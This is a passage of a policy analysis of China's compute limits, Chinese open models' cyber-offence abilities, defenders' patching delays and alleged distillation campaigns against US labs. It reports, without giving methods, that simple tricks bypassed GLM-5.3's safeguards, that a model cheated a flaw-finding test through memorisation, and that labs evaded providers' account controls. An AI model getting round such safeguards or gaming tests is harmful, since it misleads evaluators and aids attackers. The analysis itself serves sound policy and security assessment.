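Huang told Patel that Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips in its record year. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. American officials had thought Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 in 2025. But the 1.5 million chips amount to only 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia.

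The Council on Foreign Relations reached a similar result using assumptions deliberately generous to Huawei. Even if Huawei made two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, it would produce about 4% of Nvidia's computing power in the first year and 2% in the second. The percentage falls, despite Huawei doubling its output, because Nvidia's chips are improving too.

Huawei's chips are weaker partly because of how they are made. SMIC, the company that manufactures them in China, has no EUV machines. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, roughly half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips. Huawei could make up for this with larger pieces of silicon, but a larger piece is more likely to contain a defect. Huawei instead used smaller pieces in the Ascend 950, its main chip for 2026, which has two of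 about 400 square millimetres, compared with two of about 665 in the earlier 910C.

Memory is an even tighter limit. Investigators who took apart a 910C found processor silicon from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from the Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign memory stacks before the controls of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates this year's Ascend production as follows:

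- 750,000 of the 950PR, which uses slower, ordinary memory
- 430,000 of the 910C, using foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or that was smuggled
- 240,000 of the 950DT with Chinese high-bandwidth memory
- 80,000 of the 950DT with smuggled memory

Huawei designed its 950PR chip for the stage of inference when a model reads its prompt, because reading uses memory less heavily than writing an answer. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

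Huang told Patel that the Chinese had plenty of logic chips and of an older type of high-bandwidth memory. He may be close to right about logic chips, since memory is holding Huawei back for now. But he is probably wrong about memory, because if Huawei had plenty, it would have little reason to design half of this year's chips to work without fast memory.

### What Chinese labs say

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in July that "all the differences we see in talent, model capabilities, and applications" come down to compute, according to minutes quoted in Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. He said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. He also said the largest models in the world use about 800 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside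 a model) for each token, roughly ten times as many as China's best. DeepSeek could not afford to train a model that size even if it spent all its new funding on compute.

Neither Liang nor the company had confirmed the minutes when they appeared. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round days after the minutes went viral, which suggests that the leak was at least partly genuine. Liang had a reason to blame compute, since he was speaking to people whose money could buy more of it. But Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, written after a tour of several leading Chinese AI companies, also concluded that compute shortages were holding them back. It cites an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry.

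Mythos seems to have made DeepSeek want more compute. In June, The Information reported that the model had "spooked" the company into raising $7.4 billion, after years of Liang paying for everything himself.

The minutes also contradict Huang on Huawei. According to them, Huawei's newest large system is comparable to Nvidia's in performance and price, and the main constraint is production capacity. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s, fewer than the bigger internet companies got. Liang said those companies needed Huawei's chips more than he did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

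### Training one model

The number of chips needed for a training run is:

training operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that actually goes into the model's calculations. Chips lose the rest waiting for data. The example below uses these figures:

- The run takes 10²⁷ operations. This is an assumption, taken from Greenblatt's guess.
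- It lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. This is also an assumption.
- Utilisation is 30%, which Huawei reported for a run on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Nvidia's chips would probably do better.
- An H200 performs 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. A 910C performs about 780 trillion, since a system of 384 reaches 300,000 trillion, according to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

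For the H200:

10²⁷ ÷ (9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 390,000 chips

For the Huawei 910C:

10²⁷ ÷ (7.8 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 495,000 chips

Huawei will make about 430,000 910Cs in 2026, so a single run would use more than a year's output for 100 days. But ChinaTalk counted about 650,000 910Cs already in China, and the government could do the run if it took three-quarters of them from their owners and connected them. On these numbers, Huang is right that China has "plenty of compute to aggregate."

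In practice China would need more chips than this. The calculation doesn't allow for breakdowns, and Cunningham assumes that big clusters make progress only 40% to 75% of the time, which raises the number of 910Cs to between 660,000 and 1.2 million. The final training run may also use a fifth or less of the compute that goes into developing a model, because researchers first test designs and train smaller versions. Doing five times as many operations over a year would take about 680,000 910Cs, even without breakdowns.

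Training with 8-bit numbers, as DeepSeek does, would roughly halve the number of H200s needed, but not the number of 910Cs, which don't support the format DeepSeek uses. The number of chips needed is also proportional to the number of operations assumed for training Mythos. If it took only 10²⁶ operations, 49,000 910Cs would be enough. Meituan says it has already trained a model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim Cunningham finds technically plausible but can't verify.

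Huawei's chips also have a mixed record in training. DeepSeek once tried to train a model on them and went back to Nvidia's, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. In June a Huawei-led team said it had used 1,000 910Cs for the later, lighter stages of training on a very large DeepSeek model (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Feng (2026) noted in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers had succeeded at inference but were still struggling with training. Nobody has publicly shown a run on half a million Ascends, and utilisation would probably fall well below 30% at that size.

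### How soon

The same arithmetic gives the time that different groups of chips would need for 10²⁷ operations, assuming that each group worked as one cluster at 30% utilisation and never broke down:

| Chips | Time for one run |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's reported 20,000 H-series equivalents | over 5 years |
| Huawei's largest known site, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia | 16 months |
| 80,000 H200s, about what Nvidia's reported sales to China would buy | 16 months |
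| 200,000 H200s, the most Beijing was reportedly ready to approve | 6 to 7 months |
| All 650,000 of the 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count | 11 weeks |
| 600,000 H200s, the reported stockpile in Hong Kong | 9 weeks |
| Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre | 5 weeks |

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Inner Mongolian site at 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of Colossus 2. China may have a larger system by now. In July the Chinese company Sugon showed a system of 100,000 AI cards, which China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) called the first of that size made in China. It can't be placed in the table without a figure for each card's speed.

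The table supports Patel on timing. A Chinese lab that got the H200s waiting in Hong Kong could finish in about two months, while one that depended on Horinger would need well over a year. If pooled, the 910Cs could do the job nearly as fast, as Huang would argue, but they belong to many competing companies that already use them. China's other chips would be hard to add to the pool because chips from different makers use different software and networks. The government could order the companies to pool their chips, but other AI work would suffer during the run.

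Liang's own estimate is of the same order. Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* reports him as saying that a very large model would need around 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s or 200,000 Ascend 950s. At the speeds Cunningham estimates, 50,000 GB300s would take about seven months to do 10²⁷ operations. The 200,000 Ascends would take at least twice as long, since by Cunningham's figures one GB300 does the work of eight to ten of them in training. Liang's ratio of four to one is reasonable only for inference.

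Liang told investors that Huawei might start delivering training chips to DeepSeek as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

### How many copies could run

Patel thought a million AI hackers would be much more dangerous than a thousand. The number that China could run depends on the model's size, which Anthropic has not disclosed. The estimate here assumes that the model uses 800 billion parameters for each token, Liang's figure for the largest models. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, or 1.6 trillion in all. The estimate also assumes that each copy writes 50 tokens a second and that utilisation is 10%, lower than in training because the processor spends more time waiting for memory.

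Each copy then needs 80 trillion operations a second. At 10% utilisation, an H200 supplies 99 trillion, enough for 1.2 copies, and a 910C supplies 78 trillion, enough for about one. The model would be far too large to fit on a single chip, so a group of chips would hold it and serve many copies together. On average, each extra chip would still add about one copy, which could hack around the clock.

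By that rule, a thousand copies would need about a thousand chips, which any large Chinese AI company could spare. A million copies would need about 800,000 H200s, or more than two-fifths of China's computing power. The H200s in Hong Kong alone could run about 700,000 copies. So extra chips would matter much more for running a Chinese Mythos on a vast scale than for running it at all.

How much the extra copies matter depends on the job. Searching most of the world's software for flaws could use a great many, but an intelligence agency that wants to break into a few ministries may need only a few hundred. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek's 16,000 Ascends could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with its larger V4 model, including the text the model reads. If a model like Mythos were ten times as demanding, the same chips could still process 310 to 480 billion. The AI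 Security Institute allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its simulated company network, so one company's allocation from Huawei would cover more than 3,000 such attempts a day. Fewer attempts would succeed on real networks, which have defenders. But once China had the model, a shortage of chips would do little to protect the targets it most wanted to break into.

### Cheap energy

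Huang's first argument is that, with enough electricity, China could make up for the shortage by using four or ten times as many older chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix system takes this approach. It links 384 of the 910C chips and delivers almost twice the computing power of a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, but uses four times as much electricity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*.

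A country with cheap power can tolerate the higher energy use. At Cunningham's figure of about 23 megawatts for 16,000 Ascends, the 495,000 chips in the training example would draw roughly 700 megawatts, the output of a large power station, which China could supply. The energy gap is also shrinking in inference, where the new 950DT uses about as much energy per token as a GB300.

But electricity only removes the disadvantage of running inefficient chips. Huawei still can't make ten times as many while it is short of memory. China's large output of mainstream chips, the kind in cars and washing machines, doesn't help either. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* calculates that matching 100,000 Blackwells would take about two billion car chips.

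### Networking

When Patel objected that Huawei's memory was too slow, Huang answered that "Huawei is a networking company" and could connect its chips together. ChinaTalk argues that this confuses memory bandwidth with network bandwidth. The memory in Nvidia's H200 can deliver 4.8 terabytes a second to the processor, while the memory in Huawei's 910C can deliver only 3.2. A fast network doesn't fix that, because data moves more slowly between chips than within one. In a group of eight Blackwell chips, the memory supplies 64 terabytes a second in total and the network only 14.4.

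Dividing a model among more weak chips makes the chips wait for each other more often. ChinaTalk imagines two countries with the same total computing power, one with a small number of excellent chips and the other with millions of poor ones, and concludes that the second could not train the next generation of leading models, however many chips it added. That conclusion seems too strong if Meituan's account is true. Meituan designed its model around the limits of weak chips and says it finished training without having to redo any of it.

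Huang has a better case if one judges whole systems, as Liao's *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment* recommends. Epoch AI agrees that networking is probably where Huawei competes best. Huawei's next system is meant to join 8,192 chips, though they won't all be able to communicate at full speed at once. The system could suit models that split their work among many small "experts", because the messages between the experts are tiny. Huawei hasn't published the measurements that would show how well the system works.

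Good networking can therefore make many Ascends usable for training, but it can't make up for having too few. Software helps in a similar way. On 1 December, DeepSeek released the software it uses to run models on Ascends, so that other companies can skip much of the work of adapting their own models (Chu 2026, *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*). DeepSeek is also working with Huawei on the design of future chips, according to The Information's *How DeepSeek Is Shaping Huawei’s AI Chips*.

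### Better algorithms

Huang's strongest argument is about algorithms. He said that transistors improve by about 25% a year, while good computer science can make a model ten times as efficient. Meituan's model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion for each token, and Cunningham calculates that training it would have taken 33 times as much compute if it used them all. DeepSeek believes it gets results comparable to those of American labs with a twentieth of their computing power. It also estimates that it is 12 to 18 months behind them, so it presumably doesn't mean their latest results.

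If a Chinese lab could match Mythos with a tenth of the compute, the example would require about 50,000 chips instead of 495,000, and Huang would be right that China already has enough. No public evidence shows that a lab can do this yet, but it becomes more likely every year because the compute needed to match what Mythos could do in April 2026 keeps falling. More efficient models also need less compute to run, so the same chips would support more copies.

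Better algorithms can bring China to the level of Mythos without more chips, but they don't by themselves help it catch up with whatever the Americans have built by then. Many of the best methods are public because Chinese companies publish a lot of their work, so American labs can use them too. A lab with ten times the chips can use them to train a better model than Mythos.

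## How long the American lead lasted and how it was used

The main argument for keeping chips from China is that doing so gives defenders time to patch their software. Eight months after Anthropic's announcement, there are enough test results to estimate how much time they had.

### Forecasts

Anthropic wrote on 2 June that it expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Counting from that day, the 6-to-12-month period began on 2 December.

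Jie Tang of the Chinese lab Z.ai also made a prediction in June, though accounts of it differ. ChinaTalk reported him saying that China would have a model on a par with Mythos before the end of the year. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), he said that Z.ai would probably have an open model rivalling Fable, a newer Anthropic model. The second version is harder to fulfil because the model has to come from Z.ai and be available for anyone to download.

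Measurements by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) imply a forecast, though AISI did not make one itself. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each open model with an older closed model that did about as well, then counts the months between their releases. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On simulated networks it only matched Opus 4.5, released the previous November. GLM-5.2 was therefore four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for the open models of 2025.

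If the same gap held for Mythos Preview, an open model would match it between early August and early November. The institute cautioned that its result did not predict this, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump. Both of the open models it tested were Chinese, so it was roughly measuring the gap between the two countries, though a Chinese lab could have had a better model that it had not released.

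### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Some people thought China had caught up by June. The headline of SecureWorld's *Alert* said GLM-5.2 had "just matched Mythos on bug-finding", but the article advised scepticism about the exact percentages, partly because outside researchers could not always get access to Mythos. In AISI's broader tests, GLM-5.2 performed no better than the model before Mythos Preview.

Moonshot, another Chinese lab, released Kimi K3 on 16 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested it on The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Mythos Preview was the first model to take over. CAISI (2026) reports that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview. K3 took over the whole network in one of ten attempts, compared with three for the first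 version of Mythos Preview and six for the newer version. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish one success from three with much confidence, so K3's lower average number of steps is better evidence that it was behind the first version of Mythos Preview.

It was much further behind at building exploits. ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model earns credit for each stage it reaches:

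1. It gets the program to run the faulty code, and then to crash.
2. It reads and writes memory that should be out of reach.
3. It takes control of what the program does next.
4. It runs any code it likes, which is a complete exploit.

K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 earned its score through partial progress and did not produce a complete exploit for any of the 41 flaws. The best American models produced complete exploits for an average of 20 of the 41 and had an average score of 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. With only 41 tasks, K3's true rate of complete exploits could be as high as about 7%, which is still far below the American models' rate of about half.

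CAISI did not name the American models, so Mythos Preview may not have been among them. Anthropic had reported in May that Mythos Preview beat every other model evaluated on ExploitBench.

The scores also exaggerate the gap an attacker would notice, because the testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The public versions have those safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

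### GLM-5.3

On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and warned that it was very good at finding and exploiting flaws. The company said it would withhold the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Meanwhile, vetted security partners examined the model. Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use them, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. Anthropic's partners had been working with Mythos Preview for more than four months by then.

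Z.ai published scores comparing GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that GLM-5.3 was ahead on CyberGym but well behind on ExploitBench and a similar test, ExploitGym. Epoch AI describes Mythos 5 as a modest improvement on Mythos Preview in cyber tests. If Z.ai's figures are right, GLM-5.3 has probably also passed Mythos Preview on CyberGym, a little over four months after Anthropic's announcement.

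But Mythos Preview was not very unusual on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws. According to *Section 3*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card, the score rose from 0.51 for Opus 4.5 to 0.67 for Opus 4.6, then by the same amount to 0.83 for Mythos Preview. The sudden improvement in April was in building exploits, where Z.ai's own scores put GLM-5.3 behind.

Memorisation may also inflate a model's results when it searches open-source code for flaws. The security company Irregular planted flaws in such code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorised code contributed to the result in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can notice what someone has changed. This would not have worked for the 27-year-old flaw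 in OpenBSD, because no correct original existed. Irregular saw closed models do the same thing, so the finding casts more doubt on the test than on GLM-5.3.

Irregular also tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multistage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months earlier. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models.

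Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, and double that would be 48%, still well below the American average in July.

Anthropic nevertheless concluded that its head start was over. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same tricks did not work on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and wants tighter controls on China, so it has reasons to sound alarmed, but its claim is compatible with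 Z.ai's less flattering scores, since GLM-5.3 can apparently do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview, only less reliably.

By Anthropic's own account, the first Chinese rival arrived less than four months after the company had predicted a wait of 6 to 12 months. The forecast was about many developers, so it may still turn out to be right. By mid-August, Tang's prediction had come true for finding flaws but probably not for building exploits.

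### What Moonshot's hacking test measures

The best evidence of faster progress comes from Moonshot. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October and said it had deliberately reduced the model's hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Moonshot had not set out to train the model to attack software. It traced the ability to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming exercises.

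*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains how the company measured the effect. The test uses recently disclosed flaws in programs such as Linux and Node.js, with their usual defences switched on. The model gets the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has to make the program run code of its choosing. It passes if one of three attempts works. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. Kimi K3 had solved 33%, according to "Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills" (The Next Web, October 2026).

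Moonshot designed and ran this test itself, and Mythos Preview has no score on it. The test also seems much easier than ExploitBench. Both require a model to run its own code, and K3 did so for a third of the flaws in Moonshot's test but for none of ExploitBench's 41 V8 flaws. K3.1 Pro's score of 81% therefore does not show that it has caught up. Moonshot says the model is still behind closed models that have been on sale for three months or more.

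The test still matters because it measures what an attacker does after a patch comes out, much as Anthropic's April exercise with known Linux flaws did. A Chinese model can be dangerous even if it is worse than Mythos Preview at finding flaws, because it can attack unpatched machines through the flaws that Glasswing's members have already found. K3.1 Pro's weights have been public since 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026).

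### When other American labs caught up

OpenAI caught up on network attacks within weeks. Its GPT-5.5 took over the test network The Last Ones as often as the first version of Mythos Preview did, and AISI dates both models' jumps in ability to April.

Other companies took longer to match Mythos Preview at building exploits. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, Epoch AI's review in June found it well ahead of GPT-5.5 at this task and about seven months ahead of the long-run trend. By the Kimi K3 tests in July, the leading American models as a group could write complete exploits for about half the flaws in ExploitBench. Some of those models may have been Anthropic's, so the result does not show when a second company reached the same level.

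By then, four closed models on general release had also taken over The Last Ones, and the best models did so in six or seven out of ten attempts. Attackers were therefore not limited to China's open models, although to use the closed ones they would have had to get past the American companies' safeguards and monitoring.

### What Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic has published much more about the flaws Glasswing found than about those that were fixed. By 2 June the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, far more than had been patched. On 8 October Anthropic said the programme had not yet reduced the risk enough.

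Checking the model's reports caused the first delay. Anthropic projected that the open-source scan would yield nearly 3,900 serious flaws, which implies that the model had rated about 6,200 reports high or critical. By 22 May, six weeks after the launch, outside reviewers had checked 1,752 of them, a little over a quarter. One in ten of the reviewed reports was wrong, and each wrong report takes up a volunteer maintainer's time.

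Epoch AI noted a spike in new entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws, but could not tell how much of it was due to the model. Spending on finding flaws had surged at the same time, and older models or people might have found many of them with the same money.

The usual disclosure rules also limit what a head start can achieve. If maintainers take the full 90 days to write a patch and researchers wait another 45 before publishing the details, publication comes 135 days after the flaw is reported to the maintainers.

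| Flaw found | Patch released | Details published |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 6 July | 20 August |
| 22 May | 20 August | 4 October |
| 2 June | 31 August | 15 October |

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August. Under these assumptions, only flaws found within about eight days of Anthropic's announcement would have gone through the whole cycle by then. If a flaw was found on 22 May, owners of the affected software would have had about a week to install the patch. Many maintainers work faster than this, especially on browsers, but many never produce a patch.

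### Why installing patches takes so long

An AI model can write a patch in minutes, but it can't do most of the steps that follow. If the flaw is in Linux, for example, the maintainers first have to check that the patch doesn't break anything else. Then every company that sells a product with Linux inside, such as a router or a hospital monitor, has to add the patch to its own version and test it again. Owners can install the patch only after that, and only if they hear about it.

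Patching is harder for power and water companies because it usually requires restarting a machine, and a computer that controls a turbine or a pump may run continuously until the next planned shutdown, which can be a year away. The equipment often lasts for decades, and its manufacturer may refuse to support a system with changes it hasn't approved. An operator also has to weigh the risk of an attack against the risk that a bad update will cut off the water, so waiting can be sensible for each operator even if it leaves the country exposed.

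The manufacturer rather than the hospital often controls the software on a scanner or an infusion pump. Staff can't update a device while a patient is using it, and small hospitals may have nobody whose main job is security. WannaCry disrupted hospitals across Britain two months after Microsoft released the patch.

Abandoned software is the worst case. A company may have gone out of business, or a volunteer may have lost interest, while other people's products still depend on the code. Somebody could use a model to write the patch, but there may be nobody with the authority to publish it or a way to send it to the devices. Owners then have to replace the equipment or cut it off from the network, and both cost much more than an update.

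Moonshot argues that defenders can use open models to check old code that rarely gets a security review. Chinese banks and hospitals that had no access to Glasswing can also use them, as can small water companies everywhere. The release of GLM-5.3 in August made a capable tool available to all of them and to attackers on the same day.

### Attacks so far

After returning from Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that were being used in cyberattacks. The Reuters report of the interview, carried by AsiaOne, gives no example or evidence. Bessent did not say which models he meant, who had used them or whether an attack had succeeded.

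He could well be right. Anyone can download these models, and AISI found that the safeguards on recent ones hardly hindered it. They are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that a full run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An attacker could make about seventy attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though this helps only if the model doesn't get stuck in the same place every time.

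But attackers who use a Chinese model are not necessarily using one as good as Mythos Preview. In June, before GLM-5.3 came out, a researcher told Axios that much of the AI-written malware seen in real attacks was not very good, and that few attackers had the skill to use AI on a large scale. Up to August, the hackers Anthropic caught misusing Claude had used models weaker than Mythos.

This evidence covers American models better than Chinese ones. Anthropic can see what its customers ask Claude to do, but nobody can monitor a copy of GLM-5.3 on a criminal's own server. Investigators would have to infer from the attack that a model had helped, and often could not tell which one. The small number of documented cases is therefore somewhat reassuring about the spring and summer, when the strongest models were mostly available only through an account with their developer, but it is weak evidence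 about the months since.

### How much of the lead came from chip controls

In June Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI as well as the Chinese labs at building exploits, even though OpenAI could buy all the American chips it could pay for. The export controls can therefore explain only the extra time that Chinese labs needed compared with OpenAI. For network attacks, that was at least a few months, since OpenAI caught up with the first version of Mythos Preview within weeks and Kimi K3 was still behind in July.

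Several other things slowed the Chinese labs. American companies have far more money, for instance, and lifting the controls would not have changed that. But distillation probably shortened the delay.

The autumn's improvements needed less new hardware than one might expect. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training an existing model further rather than building a new one. Moonshot did the same with K3.1 Pro, and the share of flaws the model could exploit in the company's test rose from 33% to 90.5% in about three months, before the company removed the security material. Moonshot says this took substantially more compute for reinforcement learning. More chips might have brought the improvement sooner, as Patel would argue, but the company found enough of them while the controls were in force.

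H200 sales did not cause the catching up either. The gap AISI measured had already shrunk from 6–10 months to 4–7 months by June, before any significant number of H200s reached the mainland. The first large deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent, not to Z.ai or Moonshot. Opponents of the sales therefore can't blame them for GLM-5.3, but supporters of the controls still have to explain why the gap narrowed while the controls were tight.

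Supporters of the export controls could answer that the American lead would have narrowed faster without them. That is plausible, and no test can rule it out. But if the whole gap was four to seven months, and money, talent and Anthropic's own lead over its American rivals account for some of it, the controls probably contributed a few months at most. If they accounted for a third of the gap, for example, they added six to ten weeks.

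A ten-week delay is valuable if people use the time. If GLM-5.3 had appeared ten weeks later, in early November, the 135 days under the usual disclosure rules would have ended even for a flaw found on 2 June. A browser maker could have protected nearly all its users in that time, but a water company that shuts down its pumps once a year would probably still have been waiting for its next shutdown.

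## Copied outputs, model access and rented chips

A Chinese lab that can't buy enough chips can train its model on the answers of an American model. It can also use the American model through someone else's account, or rent Nvidia's chips in a third country. If Chinese labs can do these things on a large enough scale, refusing to sell China chips gains much less time than the policy's supporters hope. Washington tried to restrict all three in 2026, and twice it used export rules that officials had designed for things that cross a border.

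### How distillation works

To distil a model, developers send it many questions, keep the useful answers, and train a weaker model on them. Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student.

A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it gives every possible token a probability. For each token in the teacher's answer, the training program calculates −log p, where p is the probability the student gave that token. The result is about 0.1 if p is 90% and 4.6 if p is 1%. The program then changes the student's parameters slightly to reduce the total. After enough examples, the student writes much as the teacher does. The developers need only the teacher's text, which anyone with an account can collect.

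Training on copied outputs works much better when the text includes the working as well as the answer, though in one experiment the gain was much smaller on hard problems. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes the experiment, which used Llama-3.2-3B, a very small open model. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the model solved under 1% before training, 3.4% after training on questions and final answers, and 52% to 55% after training on full solutions from Gemini, Claude and GPT models. On MATH, a harder set, it solved 11% after training on final answers alone and 12% to 16% after training on full solutions.

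Larger models learn more from another model's outputs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares several open models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5%. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on its outputs scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

Distillation also saves money, because a lab can pay for an expensive answer once and train on it many times. A former Alibaba engineer gave this reason in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation that drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and ended up with 10,750 examples for training one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The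 researchers warned that a lab that relied too heavily on distillation would have to wait for others' breakthroughs.

In August Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had also trained defence systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026).

### The advisory of 8 September

American companies had complained about distillation for months before the government published its own accusations. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said in February that Chinese labs had made 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai.

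In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accept that distillation is a legitimate technique but object to how the six companies got the outputs and how much they took. The agencies allege that the companies extracted billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The companies allegedly sent requests through "transfer stations", grey-market services that pass a question on to an American model and hide where it came from. According to the agencies, they also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. When an American company blocked one route, their software allegedly switched to another, and it also checked whether the answers had deliberately been made worse.

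The allegations most relevant to Mythos Preview concern Moonshot and Z.ai. The agencies say that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They also say that by mid-2026 Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was about as good at network attacks as the first version of Mythos Preview. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. Neither company could have copied Mythos Preview through an ordinary account, because Anthropic never put it on sale. Withholding the model therefore protected it from copying as well as misuse, until models of similar ability went on sale.

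For the Moonshot allegation to be true, the company must have collected the data either before Fable 5 became unavailable on 12 June or in the fifteen days between its return on 1 July and K3's release on 16 July. That schedule is tight but possible, because developers usually add this kind of data late in training and don't need much of it. Epoch AI says about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1.

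The dates in the allegation about DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of DeepSeek's models and gave the wrong end date. But DeepSeek can't have used either model to train the original R1, which it released in January 2025.

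Anthropic attributes more than 28.8 million exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American think tank SCSP, includes these figures but cautions that nobody has independently verified them. The alleged Alibaba-linked exchanges came from almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, an average of about 26 a day per account. A busy programmer could easily make that many, so few of the accounts would have looked suspicious alone. Anthropic had to find what thousands of them had in common to spot the campaign.

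### China's reply

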